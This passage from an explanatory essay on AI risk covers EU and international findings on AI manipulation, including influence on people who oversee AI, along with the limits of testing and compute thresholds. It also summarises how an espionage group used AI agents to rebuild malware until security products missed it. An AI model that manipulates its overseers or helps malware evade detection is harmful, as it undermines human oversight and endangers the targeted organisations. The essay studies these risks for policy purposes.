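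The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also lists harmful manipulation among the systemic risks that developers of the most advanced models must assess. This risk covers attempts to influence large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, who can include the people who oversee AI. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of evidence, AI content can match human persuasion in experiments, and real-world manipulation is documented but not widespread.

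OpenAI's approach fits the finding that harm depends heavily on who distributes the material, but it cannot cover people who use downloaded models. Testing for dangerous capability before release can catch a model that would manipulate its own users, but only if the test measures the right thing, and an opinion scale may not. The European rules illustrate the problem with thresholds. They presume that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, while Llama 3.1 8B took about 7 × 10²³, roughly a fourteenth of that.

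### Risks from inventive models

An invention can do harm without persuading anyone. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group that used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malicious software. If a product had detected it, the agents modified and rebuilt the software until the products no longer did, then prepared it for further attacks. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe.

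The agents could succeed at this because, as in mathematics, where models also do well, a program can check each attempt and try again. Nobody has to find the result convincing, so greater capability can lead to harm more directly here than in persuasion, and limits on the strongest models are easier to justify. Even so, the espionage group did not use Anthropic's strongest models, and its success depended on working code and repeated testing rather than elegant prose.
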